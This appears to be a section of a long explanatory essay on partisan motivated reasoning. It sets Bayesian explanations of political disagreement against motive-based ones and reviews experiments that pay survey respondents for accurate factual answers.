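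The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in a widely read 2007 essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, arguing that people treat political debate as a war in which "arguments are soldiers". Once they know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else would help the enemy. He thought this could happen even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work. He advised people who want to teach good reasoning to avoid current politics and, if they need a political example, to use one like Louis XVI in the French Revolution.

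The debating study supports part of this. Being on a side was enough to change what people believed, even when they had been on it for only 15 minutes and knew it had been assigned at random. But the debaters did not dismiss every opposing argument. After an hour of trying to win, they still attributed about 45% of the arguments they could think of to the other side. Wood and Porter's partisans also accepted corrections that hurt their own party. Such bias is not limited to politics, since people distort evidence about their own intelligence in much the same way.

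Yudkowsky's explanation is that our ancestors could be killed for taking the wrong side in a political argument. None of these experiments tests that. People would behave in much the same way if they had learned as children that their friends dislike disloyalty, or if one-sidedness were a side effect of looking for arguments to persuade others. It also isn't obvious that dangerous politics would favour biased reasoning. Someone who might die for backing the wrong leader would have a strong reason to defend his side in public, but an equally strong reason to judge correctly, in private, which side was going to win.

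## Could partisans be reasoning correctly from different starting points?

People who start with different beliefs, or trust different sources, can react differently to the same evidence even if all of them only want the truth. For example, Joe might doubt Marta's study of handgun laws because it contradicts three others he has read, and he would doubt it just as much if his family had never owned a gun. A number of psychologists and philosophers think much of what researchers have called motivated reasoning fits this description.

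### Doubting a surprising study

The argument usually starts from the capital punishment experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. The 48 students, who either supported or opposed the death penalty, each read one study on each side. They rated research more highly when they liked the result, which psychologists call biased assimilation, and both supporters and opponents then said they had become surer of their original view. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people scrutinize unwelcome arguments more closely, as Taber and Lodge later found with their students.

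This can be perfectly sensible. If Owen's bathroom scales show that he has lost 20 kilos overnight, he should suspect the scales. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose Marta is 80% confident that concealed-carry laws raise the murder rate. She thinks that half of all studies on the subject are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. A sound study then has a 74% chance of agreeing with her (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and an unsound one has a 50% chance. If all she knows about a study is that it agrees with her, the probability that it is sound is

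$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{(0.5 \times 0.74) + (0.5 \times 0.5)} = \frac{0.37}{0.62} \approx 60\%$$

If the study disagrees with her, the same calculation gives 34%. Joe, who is only 20% confident of the claim, should reach the opposite verdict on each study. They would disagree about the quality of research much as the students did, and neither would have made a mistake.

But on the assumptions in this calculation, neither Marta nor Joe has any reason to become more extreme after reading one study on each side. The unwelcome study should reduce Marta's confidence from 80% to 63%, even though she doubts it. If she then reads a similar study with the opposite result, she should return to 80%. Lord and colleagues accepted that people may judge a study by what they already know, but they objected to people then treating that judgment as new support for the belief it came from.

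Biased assimilation, the part of the 1979 result that is compatible with good reasoning, has also held up better than polarisation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and found polarisation in people's own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people with moderate views more extreme, but not often.

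### Trusting different sources

Now suppose that Helen and Joe have no opinion about whether murders rose in their city last year, so both start at 50%. A local newspaper reports that they did. Helen thinks the paper is right about such things 80% of the time, while Joe thinks it is wrong 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives Helen's new confidence on the left and Joe's on the right:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{(0.5 \times 0.8) + (0.5 \times 0.2)} = 80\% \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{(0.5 \times 0.4) + (0.5 \times 0.6)} = 40\%$$

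Helen and Joe began with the same belief and read the same report, but they are now 40 points apart. If the paper printed two more independent reports of the same thing, and neither reader reconsidered how reliable the paper was, Helen's confidence would rise to 98% and Joe's would fall to 23%.

If Joe thought the newspaper no more reliable than a coin toss, he would stay at 50%. To move away from what it reports, he has to think it is wrong more often than right. That is strong distrust, but some people do seem to distrust a source this much. *Rational Irrationality* fitted Bayesian models to data on beliefs about climate change, and attributed cases of Americans moving away from the scientific consensus to a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists.

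Trust matters so much because hardly anyone can personally check the evidence on climate change or vaccines. Levy (2022) builds a general theory on this fact in *Bad Beliefs*. He defines a bad belief, roughly, as one that conflicts with the view of the relevant experts even though that view is easy to find out. Levy had started writing a book that explained such beliefs by failures of reasoning, but he changed his mind during the COVID-19 lockdowns. He now argues that people mostly acquire bad beliefs the same way others acquire good ones, by deferring to sources they have reason to trust. He compares them to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

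Levy emphasizes what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. Joe can't check the statistics in Marta's study, but he has a real reason to doubt it if he notices that people who share his values, and who have been right about other things, think it is worthless. Levy therefore wants to improve the environment in which people form beliefs, for example by making it harder for unqualified people to look like experts, and expects less from teaching critical thinking.

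His theory explains how intelligent people can hold wild beliefs, and some earlier results fit it well. Partisans who could consult a highly accurate computer mostly did so, and people who received feedback on their sources learned to trust the reliable ones whichever side they were on. But the theory doesn't explain why Joe trusts the people he does. It is sensible for him to use shared values to judge who might deceive him about guns. Participants in the shape experiment, however, also rated like-minded advisers as better at recognising a "blap", a skill that has nothing to do with shared values. They may have made an honest mistake. But people can also trust a source because they like what it says, and if Joe does this, his deference is an indirect form of motivated reasoning.

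### When the same evidence should push people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, even if they agree about how the evidence works. Many psychologists used to think this was impossible. In the paper's example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and a test shows high cholesterol. Both doctors know that this result is most likely if the patient has the first disease and low blood sugar, or the second disease and high blood sugar. The test should therefore make a doctor who expects low blood sugar more confident in the first disease, and a doctor who expects high blood sugar more confident in the second.

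People can rationally move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence only when something besides the disputed claim affects that evidence. If the doctors agreed on how likely the test result was under each disease, they would have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues examined eight simple arrangements of a claim, a piece of evidence and at most one other factor, and proved that three of them allow people to move in opposite directions, either further apart or towards each other. The other five allow neither, so moving apart is not in itself less rational than coming together.

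Jern and colleagues then applied this to the death penalty students. They suggested that a student might believe that researchers tend to find what they already expect, and that most researchers disagree with the student. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks researchers lean against it, so that a study has a 50% chance of reporting that executions deter murder if they really do, and a 10% chance if they don't. A study that reports deterrence then multiplies his odds that executions deter murder by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). One that reports no deterrence multiplies them by only 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9), because he thought that result fairly likely either way. Reading both takes him from 80% to 92% confident in deterrence. An opponent who thinks researchers lean the other way would go from 20% to 8%.

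Even the polarisation in the 1979 experiment could have been rational. But both groups would have had to think that most researchers were against them, and at least one group would have been wrong. Nobody asked the students what they thought of researchers. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found in simulations that this kind of divergence was fairly common among the Bayesian models they considered. The simulations don't show how common the necessary assumptions are among people.

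People do diverge like this when they have nothing at stake. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues recruited 314 Americans to closely repeat an experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants read about a patient who might have one of four invented diseases, split evenly between two types, and saw how common each disease was. They then saw two test results that named different diseases, so at least one had to be wrong. In one condition, the first test named a common disease and the second a rare one. Participants should have trusted the first test and become surer of the type they already thought more likely. For other participants, the frequencies were reversed, so the same results should have made them surer of the opposite type.

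In that condition, 45% of participants became more confident in their first opinion, compared with 31% of those whose results gave them no reason to. But average confidence changed by about the same amount in both groups, whereas an ideal reasoner who started at 65% would have reached 83%, so people moved apart less than they should have. In the model that best matched their answers, people consider only two possibilities at a time. The Purdue students had a similar limitation when they considered one explanation and ignored the other, so limited attention can evidently reduce polarisation as well as cause it.

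### Predicting your own change of mind

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that most rational explanations of polarisation leave out an important fact, which is that people's beliefs often change in ways anyone could have predicted. Suppose Helen is about to join a gun club and will spend every weekend there for ten years. She can already guess which way her opinions will move.

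A standard Bayesian can't expect her own reasonable opinions to move in a particular direction. On the figures used earlier, Marta expects 62% of studies to agree with her, which would raise her confidence to 90%, and 38% to disagree, which would lower it to 63%. On average, she expects to end up at

$$(0.62 \times 90\%) + (0.38 \times 63\%) \approx 80\%$$

If a partisan reasons correctly, the average confidence she expects to have after seeing new evidence equals her confidence now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If she knew that a year of reading would make her more confident, and that the change would be reasonable, she should already be more confident today.

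In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that people polarise predictably, and that standard Bayesian theory counts this as irrational whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. He concludes that the theory is wrong. His alternative depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves even a careful person unsure how confident to be. If Joe searches Marta's study for a flaw and finds one, he has a clear reason to reject the study. If he finds none, he may have missed one, so he can't easily tell how much more confident in the study he should be. Dorst argues that Joe can reasonably expect each search to make his beliefs more accurate, even if a long series of searches will predictably move his views further from Marta's.

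This is a more realistic picture of how people read research than one in which every study comes with a known likelihood ratio. It also explains how someone could feel fair at every step and still drift a long way. But Joe drifts only if he keeps looking for flaws in the studies he disagrees with and not in the others. He may do this because he expects the studies he disagrees with to have more flaws. But if he knows he has been doing it for years, updating in good faith would seem to require him to allow for the flaws he never looked for in the studies he agreed with.

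### What the usual experiments mix up

In the causal inference paper from the first section, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand turned arguments like these into a criticism of research methods. What partisans want to be true is nearly always what they already believe, so most experiments can't separate the effects of the two. Williams (2023) sets out this criticism in detail in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, although he thinks partisans are biased.

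This objection also applies to studies that don't use reversed results or party cues. Viewers who saw the same protesters as peaceful or threatening, depending on the protesters' cause, may have had firm expectations about how anti-abortion or gay rights campaigners behave. Even the errors people make with tables about gun control can be explained without a political motive. People find it hard to judge the logic of an argument when they disbelieve its conclusion, even if the conclusion has nothing to do with politics, such as "mice are insects".

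The psychologist Keith Stanovich has replied that motives may have produced the prior beliefs. Williams agrees that this is possible, but the experiments can't show it, because they measure only what people do with beliefs they already hold.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand suggested better tests. Researchers could use topics on which people have no prior beliefs, measure prior beliefs and adjust for them, or change people's goals directly. Each is difficult, and a determined critic can nearly always think of a belief that would make a participant's answer reasonable.

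### A message that should change nothing

Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect*, introduced in the first section, comes closest to removing the influence of prior beliefs. In one question, participants learned that the United States had 54 murders per million people in 2008 and guessed the figure for 2016. Suppose Joe answers 60 because he thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A computer then randomly picks one of two sources, which tells him only that the answer is higher than 60 or that it is lower. The message is always true if it comes from True News and always false if it comes from Fake News. Joe knows this, but he doesn't know which source sent his message.

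If Joe sees "higher", he should ask how likely each source was to send that message. True News sends it if the answer is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 60. By his own account, each has a probability of one half:

$$\frac{P(\text{"higher"} \mid \text{True News})}{P(\text{"higher"} \mid \text{Fake News})} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1$$

He therefore can't infer anything about the source from this message, and he couldn't from "lower" either. He also can't favour a source he trusts, because he doesn't know which source sent the message.

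About 1,000 Americans answered questions like this on nine political topics. They thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted political messages that suited their party about 4 points more than messages on neutral questions, and political messages that didn't about 5 points less. The bias appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

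Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political questions, but not on neutral ones. This makes sense if their wishes had already affected their guesses. Someone who guesses too high because a high number suits her party will get a message from Fake News that the answer is even higher, which also suits her party.

Thaler let half of the participants guess again after the message, and they were more likely to change their answer when the message suited their party. If they had been cheering for their party instead of giving their real opinion, despite having a bonus to earn, their first guesses would already have done that, and they would have had no reason to move further toward their party's side.

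A more serious worry is that participants' first guesses may not have matched their beliefs. Suppose they thought the two sources equally likely, but privately believed there was a 54.5% chance that the truth lay on their party's side of the number they gave. Bayes' rule would then make them 54.5% confident in a congenial message and 45.5% confident in an uncongenial one, which is the whole 9-point gap. A small tendency to give a moderate first guess, perhaps to seem reasonable, could therefore produce the same gap as motivated reasoning. Thaler checked for some signs of this and found that people did not spend longer thinking about congenial messages, and that the bias was much the same when the guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower limits they gave. These checks make an error in the guesses less plausible, but they could easily miss an error of 4 or 5 percentage points.

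Even if Thaler is right, motives may explain only a modest part of why partisans disagree. Differences in how much people trusted congenial messages accounted for 13% of the variation in their political beliefs, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their state combined. The different sources and experiences that Levy describes could explain much of the rest.

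### Partisans as press secretaries

Williams thinks critics are right about most of the older experiments but wrong to conclude that motives play no part. He thinks a theory should both fit the results and explain why partisan beliefs lean the way they do. Hearing different news could make Democrats and Republicans disagree about the economy in many ways, but each side's beliefs tend to make its own party look good.

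His explanation is that identifying with a party gives people a motive to argue for it, and they come to believe what they would need to say. He compares them to press secretaries. A good press secretary selects and interprets facts to suit an employer but rarely invents them, because obvious lies persuade nobody. This would explain why partisans often accept bad news and then disagree about what it means. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one sample came to agree on roughly how many American soldiers had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. They still disagreed about whether the number was high and why the weapons had not been found.

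It would also explain why partisans believe things they find distressing. Someone who thinks crime is out of control gets no comfort from the belief, but can use it to argue against the party in power. This fits Thaler's other finding, described in the previous section, that people don't favour news just because it is pleasant.

Partisans may repeat flattering beliefs because they hear them from politicians and commentators they sincerely trust. Williams answers that people also interpret events in their group's favour without being told how, and that sports fans and rival nations do much the same. He adds that partisan media are so plainly biased that people who only wanted the truth would be more careful with them. This last point is weaker than it looks, because each side finds the other's media plainly biased and its own fairly reliable, as Levy would expect.

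### What each side leaves unexplained

Experiments in which researchers, or chance, gave people a motive are the hardest for motive-free theories to explain. The debaters described earlier came to believe in the side they had drawn, and the people in Munich favoured good news about their intelligence only if they had just read that the test mattered. Different prior beliefs or sources can't easily explain either result. Anyone who thinks partisans have no such bias needs to explain why party loyalty should work differently. Some partisan bias also remained in the large American study of tables after the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs.

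Theories based on motives have difficulty explaining cases where the bias they predict didn't appear. American partisans read tables about masks and lockdowns equally well whichever side the numbers supported, and Coppock's participants usually moved towards evidence they disliked. Williams can answer that a press secretary has to remain believable. But unless he can say in advance how much evidence a partisan will resist, his theory fits stubbornness and open-mindedness equally well. The theory also seems to imply that partisans should study their opponents' arguments so they can answer them, but some research finds that partisans avoid those arguments, which Williams admits is awkward for him. People's expectations also affected how they read the numbers about skin cream, on which no party has a position.

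In *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, Jettinghoff (2025) looked for a bias that prior beliefs would not justify. A sensible person may examine surprising evidence more closely, but that gives her no reason to lower her standards for evidence she likes. In four studies, people were more willing to count an anecdote, or the opinion of a single non-expert, as evidence when it supported what they preferred to believe. Whether anecdotes count as evidence at all shouldn't depend on which side they help, even if, as a Bayesian could reply, a story is more likely to be true when it fits what one already knows. The results are good evidence of a double standard, but its cause is less clear because people mostly prefer what they already believe.

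### Approving of bias

Kunda and many later psychologists assumed that people want to be objective, and so can favour a conclusion only if they don't notice themselves doing it. But when Jettinghoff asked people what should guide their beliefs about facts, many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence those beliefs alongside accuracy. Only people who approved of social and emotional influences showed signs of a self-serving bias. In two further experiments, however, even people who said they valued evidence alone were more willing to count anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion.

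Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, describe similar results. In one study, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested he had a high chance of divorce. They thought he was more justified in believing his chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. In another, participants thought someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about its prospects, but someone who had already opened one should be overconfident.

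A false belief about a wife or a friend might do some good. A husband who is sure of his marriage may try harder to save it, whereas a partisan can't lower the murder rate by believing that handguns prevent crime. People might approve of loyalty to a wife or a friend and still think that loyalty to a party is a poor reason to believe anything. If some people do approve of such loyalty in politics, pointing out their bias may achieve little, since they would first need convincing that accuracy matters more than loyalty.

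### Bias in defence of a group

Some philosophers also defend biased reasoning, at least for a community as a whole. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most of the evidence suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. If everyone had followed that evidence, medicine might have abandoned a correct idea. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model to show that having some stubborn members can make a community less likely to give up a good theory too soon, as long as they share what they find.

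A philosophical argument from 2025 applies this idea to identity-protective reasoning in marginalised groups. In the 19th century, doctors agreed that long-distance running was dangerous for women, and because race organisers excluded women, there was little evidence to the contrary. A woman who weighed the available evidence impartially would probably have accepted the doctors' view. One who resented what it implied about women would have looked harder for its weaknesses, and she would have been right. The philosopher Catharine Saint-Croix calls it "evidential oppression" when society distorts the available evidence against a group. The 2025 argument is that members of such a group may reasonably lean the other way to compensate, so that identity-protective reasoning brings them closer to the truth. A powerful group that reasoned the same way would add to a distortion that already favoured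 it.

Unlike Levy and Dorst, defenders of this view accept that a motive influences people's reasoning. They also require that people give way when the evidence against them is strong enough, and that groups hear what other groups have found. Even then, the bias could protect false beliefs along with true ones, since a group's identity may include opinions about diet or gun laws on which nobody has distorted the evidence. Powerful people can also influence which beliefs a group treats as its own, and so use its stubbornness to their advantage.

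Another risk is that people can't easily tell whether they are in the situation that would justify the bias. Conspiracy theorists also think somebody has rigged the evidence against them. Joe may believe the universities producing research on guns have never given rural families like his a fair hearing. He could be right about the universities and still be wrong about the murder rate, and he would discover that error only by reading Marta's study without trying to protect his family's view.

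## Does raising the price of error restore accurate answers?

A pollster asks Joe whether unemployment rose under a president he dislikes, and he says it did. She then offers him $2 for the correct answer, and he says it fell. Joe may have known the truth all along, or he may have believed his first answer until the money made him think for longer than a second or two.

If people get politics wrong because their mistakes have almost no consequences for them, they should do better when the consequences are larger. Researchers have tested this since 2004, mostly by paying people for correct answers to factual questions. The partisan gap in answers usually shrinks, but the size of the reduction varies widely, and the gap rarely disappears.

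### Two things a payment can do

A payment may stop expressive responding. If so, Joe knew that unemployment had fallen but said otherwise because he enjoyed criticising the president, and he valued the $2 more than that enjoyment. Surveys would then exaggerate how much partisans disagree, and Joe could still use what he knows when he votes.

The other possibility is that Joe had no figure in mind and had to work one out. When he isn't paid for accuracy, he reasons that the president is bad at the job, so unemployment must be up. Political scientists call this shortcut congenial inference, a kind of motivated reasoning. If he is paid, he also remembers that his sister found work within a week of being laid off. Joe probably takes the shortcut whenever he reads the news, since nobody pays him to be careful then. His unpaid answer may therefore be a better guide to how he thinks about politics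 than his paid one.

Some people certainly pretend to believe wrong answers. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. It is hard to believe that many of those Republicans saw more people in it, but few political questions can be settled by looking at two photographs.

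Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, used a simple model to work out whose answers a payment should change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat thinks the one that flatters her party has a probability $p$ of being right. Let $c$ be the satisfaction she gets from giving it, and $I$ the payment for a correct answer, both measured against the ordinary satisfaction of being right. She gives the flattering answer whenever

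$$c > (1 + I)(1 - 2p)$$

If $p$ is 30% and $c$ is 0.6, she gives the flattering answer when unpaid, because the right-hand side is only 0.4. A payment with $I = 1$ raises it to 0.8, and she switches to the answer she thinks is true. But if she has no idea which answer is right, $p$ is 50% and the right-hand side is zero however large the payment, so she loses nothing by giving the answer that flatters her party. If she sincerely believes the flattering answer, the payment gives her another reason to choose it.

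So paying for correct answers narrows the gap between the parties' answers only if their supporters privately lean towards the same answer. Bullock and colleagues also paid some participants for saying "don't know", to find out how many people were giving the answer that favoured their party because they didn't know the correct one.

### The early results

In their first experiment, correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Unpaid Democrats and Republicans differed by 11.8% of the length of the answer scale, and paid ones by 5.3%, a reduction of about 55%. In the second experiment, which paid money directly, the gap fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when only correct answers earned money (about 60%), and to 2.8% when "don't know" did too (about 80%). These figures are from *Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review of this research by Malka and Adelman.

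Nearly half of the answers behind the last figure were "don't know", and the researchers counted each as the average answer, which favours neither party. If the people who gave those answers would otherwise have been as partisan as everyone else, this scoring alone would have cut the gap from 5.8% to 2.9%. The extra reduction therefore shows that many partisans will admit they don't know when they are paid to, but it doesn't show that they privately agree about the facts.

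In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate and the share of Americans without health insurance. They measured bias as the percentage of errors that made a participant's own party look good minus the percentage that made it look bad. In 2004, paying $1 for each correct answer reduced bias from 12.9 points to 8.1, though the change could have been due to chance. In 2008, paying $2 reduced it from 9.9 points to 3.8, and an unpaid request to be accurate worked just as well.

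Half of the people in the 2008 survey saw questions that mentioned President George W. Bush. For them, neither the money nor the request reduced the bias. A single reminder of whose record was at stake apparently cancelled the effect of $2 an answer, and real political arguments contain many such reminders.

Malka and Adelman also point out that the partisan gaps in these experiments were small to begin with, because partisans don't argue about most of the questions. They acknowledge one exception. When asked whether unemployment had changed during Obama's first term, unpaid partisans were 36.6% of the scale apart. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap to 23.4%, and also paying for "don't know" reduced it to 14.4%. So payment can narrow a large gap, but paying only for correct answers left almost two-thirds of this one.

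### Questions that partisans argue about

In a study published in 2021, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about more contested subjects, including voter fraud, crimes by immigrants and Trump's claim that Obama had wiretapped him. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third. Participants could choose which news source to consult before answering, and payment did not change their choices. They seem to have thought their usual sources were the best place to find the truth.

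Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether people who said that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believed it. Paying people for the right answer is hard in this case, because anyone who believes the election was stolen will not trust the researcher to say what the right answer is. Graham and Yair instead let people bet on predictions that followed from the claim, and used several other methods to encourage honesty. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, about half of them with confidence.

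Paying people for accuracy also has limited effects on how they judge claims they have never heard before. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) turned 20 little-known research findings on political subjects into short messages and reversed half of them to make them false. In three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged whether each message was true. Without payment for accuracy, people in the first experiment accepted 68% of the true messages that suited their politics and 40% of those that didn't. When each correct judgment earned 10 cents and each mistake cost 10 cents, these figures were 66% and 47%.

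Stein and colleagues then raised the stakes to $1.50, so that each judgment made a difference of $3. The larger stakes did not reduce the bias any further. Payment reduced the overall bias by 34% with the small stakes and 22% with the large ones, so most of the bias remained in both cases. Participants in the second experiment missed out on an average of $7.20 each through their mistakes.

Perhaps they were unsure and let their politics break the tie. The third experiment gave them a way out, because calling a message false never earned or lost anything. In one version, calling a message true earned 50 cents if it was true and lost $1.50 if it was not. Someone who thinks it is true with probability $p$ can expect to gain from this only if

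$$0.5p - 1.5(1 - p) > 0$$

which means being more than 75% sure. More than half of the usual bias remained even so. Stein and colleagues conclude that people were confident of many of their mistakes. This assumes that participants worked out roughly how sure they needed to be, and some probably just called a message true if it sounded true. But few of them can have been knowingly defending a falsehood at that price.

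### Forecasting the economy

People who are paid for correct answers can look them up. Researchers can avoid this by asking for predictions. In spring 2025, after Trump's return to office, Republicans had become much more positive about the American economy and Democrats much more negative. Matthew Graham asked over 2,800 people to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for each correct prediction. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

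The bonus made people try harder. They spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page, presumably to look for information. But when Graham asked participants to write down their thoughts before answering, the reasoning of those offered the bonus was no more balanced than that of the others. Extra effort should have brought the two sides closer together if people had been pretending, or giving the first answer that suited their party.

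Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, got almost the opposite result at about the same time. They asked 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and 1,017 in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the following year. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Some would receive a fixed payment a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their accuracy. The table shows people's forecasts before they saw any official projections.

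| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, unpaid for accuracy | Democrats, paid | Republicans, unpaid for accuracy | Republicans, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, September 2024 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Median, September 2024 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Average, March 2025 | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Median, March 2025 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Payment had the largest effect on whichever party was out of power, which fits the idea that people were using the question to complain about the other party's president. Rholes and Wabitsch estimate that payment cut the gap between the parties by 75% before the election and 66% after it. They attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", their term for expressive responding.

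Those percentages depend heavily on extreme answers. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap by how far one party's forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the full distribution of the other's. If one Republican in ten said 50% instead of 5%, the gap would grow by 4.5 percentage points, even if everyone else agreed. Extreme answers hardly affect medians. In March 2025 the median forecasts of Democrats and Republicans were 3.2 points apart without payment and 2.0 points apart with it, a reduction of only 38%.

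People who forecast that prices will rise by half, or fall, may be expressing anger at the president, but they may also be answering carelessly. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, found that paying people makes them put more effort into inflation forecasts and reduces their disagreement by about a third. Some of the narrowing between the parties could therefore come from people of either party taking more care with an unfamiliar kind of question. Graham's results look less dramatic partly because he measured the gap differently and asked about figures due within weeks.

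### Paying people to judge the news

In 2023, Steve Rathje and three colleagues, including Jay Van Bavel, published a larger set of experiments with news headlines, involving 3,364 Americans in all. They tested two predictions of Van Bavel's identity-based model, described earlier. Paying people for accuracy should reduce partisan bias, and paying them to please their party should increase it.

In the first experiment, 462 people saw 16 headlines laid out as they would appear on Facebook. Half were true and half false, and in each half, four appealed more to Democrats and four to Republicans. One true headline reported that Facebook had removed Trump advertisements containing symbols once used by Nazis. A false one said the White House chef had quit because Trump had eaten only fast food for six months. Some participants could earn $1 for judging at least 15 headlines correctly, or 50 cents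 for 13.

The researchers measured bias as the number of headlines a person accepted that suited their own party, minus the number they accepted that suited the other party. This gap fell by 31% with payment, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31. Accuracy rose proportionally less, from 10.4 correct answers out of 16 to 11.0. Most of the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other party, which people accepted 38% of the time without payment and 52% of the time with it.

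The second experiment, with 998 people, set the motive to be accurate against the motive to belong. The researchers paid one group for correctly judging whether headlines were true, another for correctly predicting whether members of their own party would like each headline on social media, a third for both, and a fourth for neither. Participants who made these predictions did so before judging whether the headline was true.

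| Paid for | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 |
| Accuracy | 11.0 |
| Predicting what their party would like | 9.8 |
| Both | 10.4 |

People were less accurate overall when they thought about what their political allies would like. The drop was clearest among those who were also trying to be accurate, who did worse than people paid only for accuracy. The small difference between the unpaid group and those paid only to predict their party's tastes could be due to chance. Doing two tasks may also have distracted people. Still, predicting what allies will like resembles what people do on social media, where they immediately see how many friends like a post but seldom learn whether it was true.

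Many partisans already have opinions about outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News, so Rathje and his colleagues wondered whether people were reacting to the outlet's name rather than to the news itself. In their third experiment, 921 people matched to the American population judged the headlines either with or without the name of the source. Payment again improved accuracy and reduced bias. Its effects seemed somewhat smaller without the names, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was real. A smaller effect would make sense if payment helps people trust a reliable outlet they dislike.

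Participants knew that professional fact-checkers had decided which answers were correct, so those who wanted the money might have guessed what a fact-checker would say without changing their own opinion. In the fourth experiment, with 983 people, the researchers therefore gave one group reasons to be accurate and promised them feedback, but no money. This group also accepted more true headlines that favoured the other side, an effect about 63% as large as that of payment. Unlike payment, this treatment did not clearly reduce the overall bias. Guessing what fact-checkers would say is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of payment, but it could explain part of it.

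Across the four experiments, people accepted congenial false headlines just as often when they were paid for accuracy. If they had only been pretending to believe a headline, such as one saying that the White House chef quit over fast food, payment should have made them stop. Payment seems to have made people give true but unwelcome news a fairer hearing more than it stopped them pretending. In the experiments with unfamiliar research findings, however, payment did reduce belief in congenial false messages, so the pattern may depend on the particular headlines.

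Payment also seemed to help conservatives more than liberals. Conservatives judged 9.3 headlines correctly without payment and 10.1 with it, while unpaid liberals judged 10.9 correctly. The researchers say payment closed half of the gap, but this compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved with payment, so more than half of the gap must have remained when both groups were paid.

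### Why the results differ

The next table compares the main results. The studies measured partisan differences in different ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Subject | Reduction in partisan difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts, mostly little disputed | 55%, 60% |
| The same, with "don't know" also paid | The same | 80% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | Economic facts | 37% |
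| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Economic facts, president not named | 62% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Economic facts, president named | None |
| Peterson and Iyengar, 2021 | Contested political claims | About 33% |
| Rathje and others, 2023 | Political headlines | About 30% |
| Stein and colleagues | Unfamiliar research findings | 22–34% |
| Graham, 2025 | Economic figures not yet published | 14%, perhaps chance |
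| Rholes and Wabitsch | Inflation over the next year | 66–75% |

The kind of question explains some of this. Few people have strong feelings about how much interest the government pays on its debts, and their party has not told them what to say about it. But they have heard the same answer about voter fraud hundreds of times from people they trust. In the model, payment can only reveal agreement that already exists, and Democrats and Republicans may privately lean towards the same answer about debt payments but towards opposite answers about fraud.

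Familiarity matters for the same reason. If the news has widely reported that unemployment fell, a Republican may remember this and say so when offered $2 for a correct answer. When nobody has heard a claim before, both sides can rely only on their general picture of the world, and those pictures differ, so payment may change little. The same can happen with a familiar claim if each side has heard a different version of it, as with the 2020 election.

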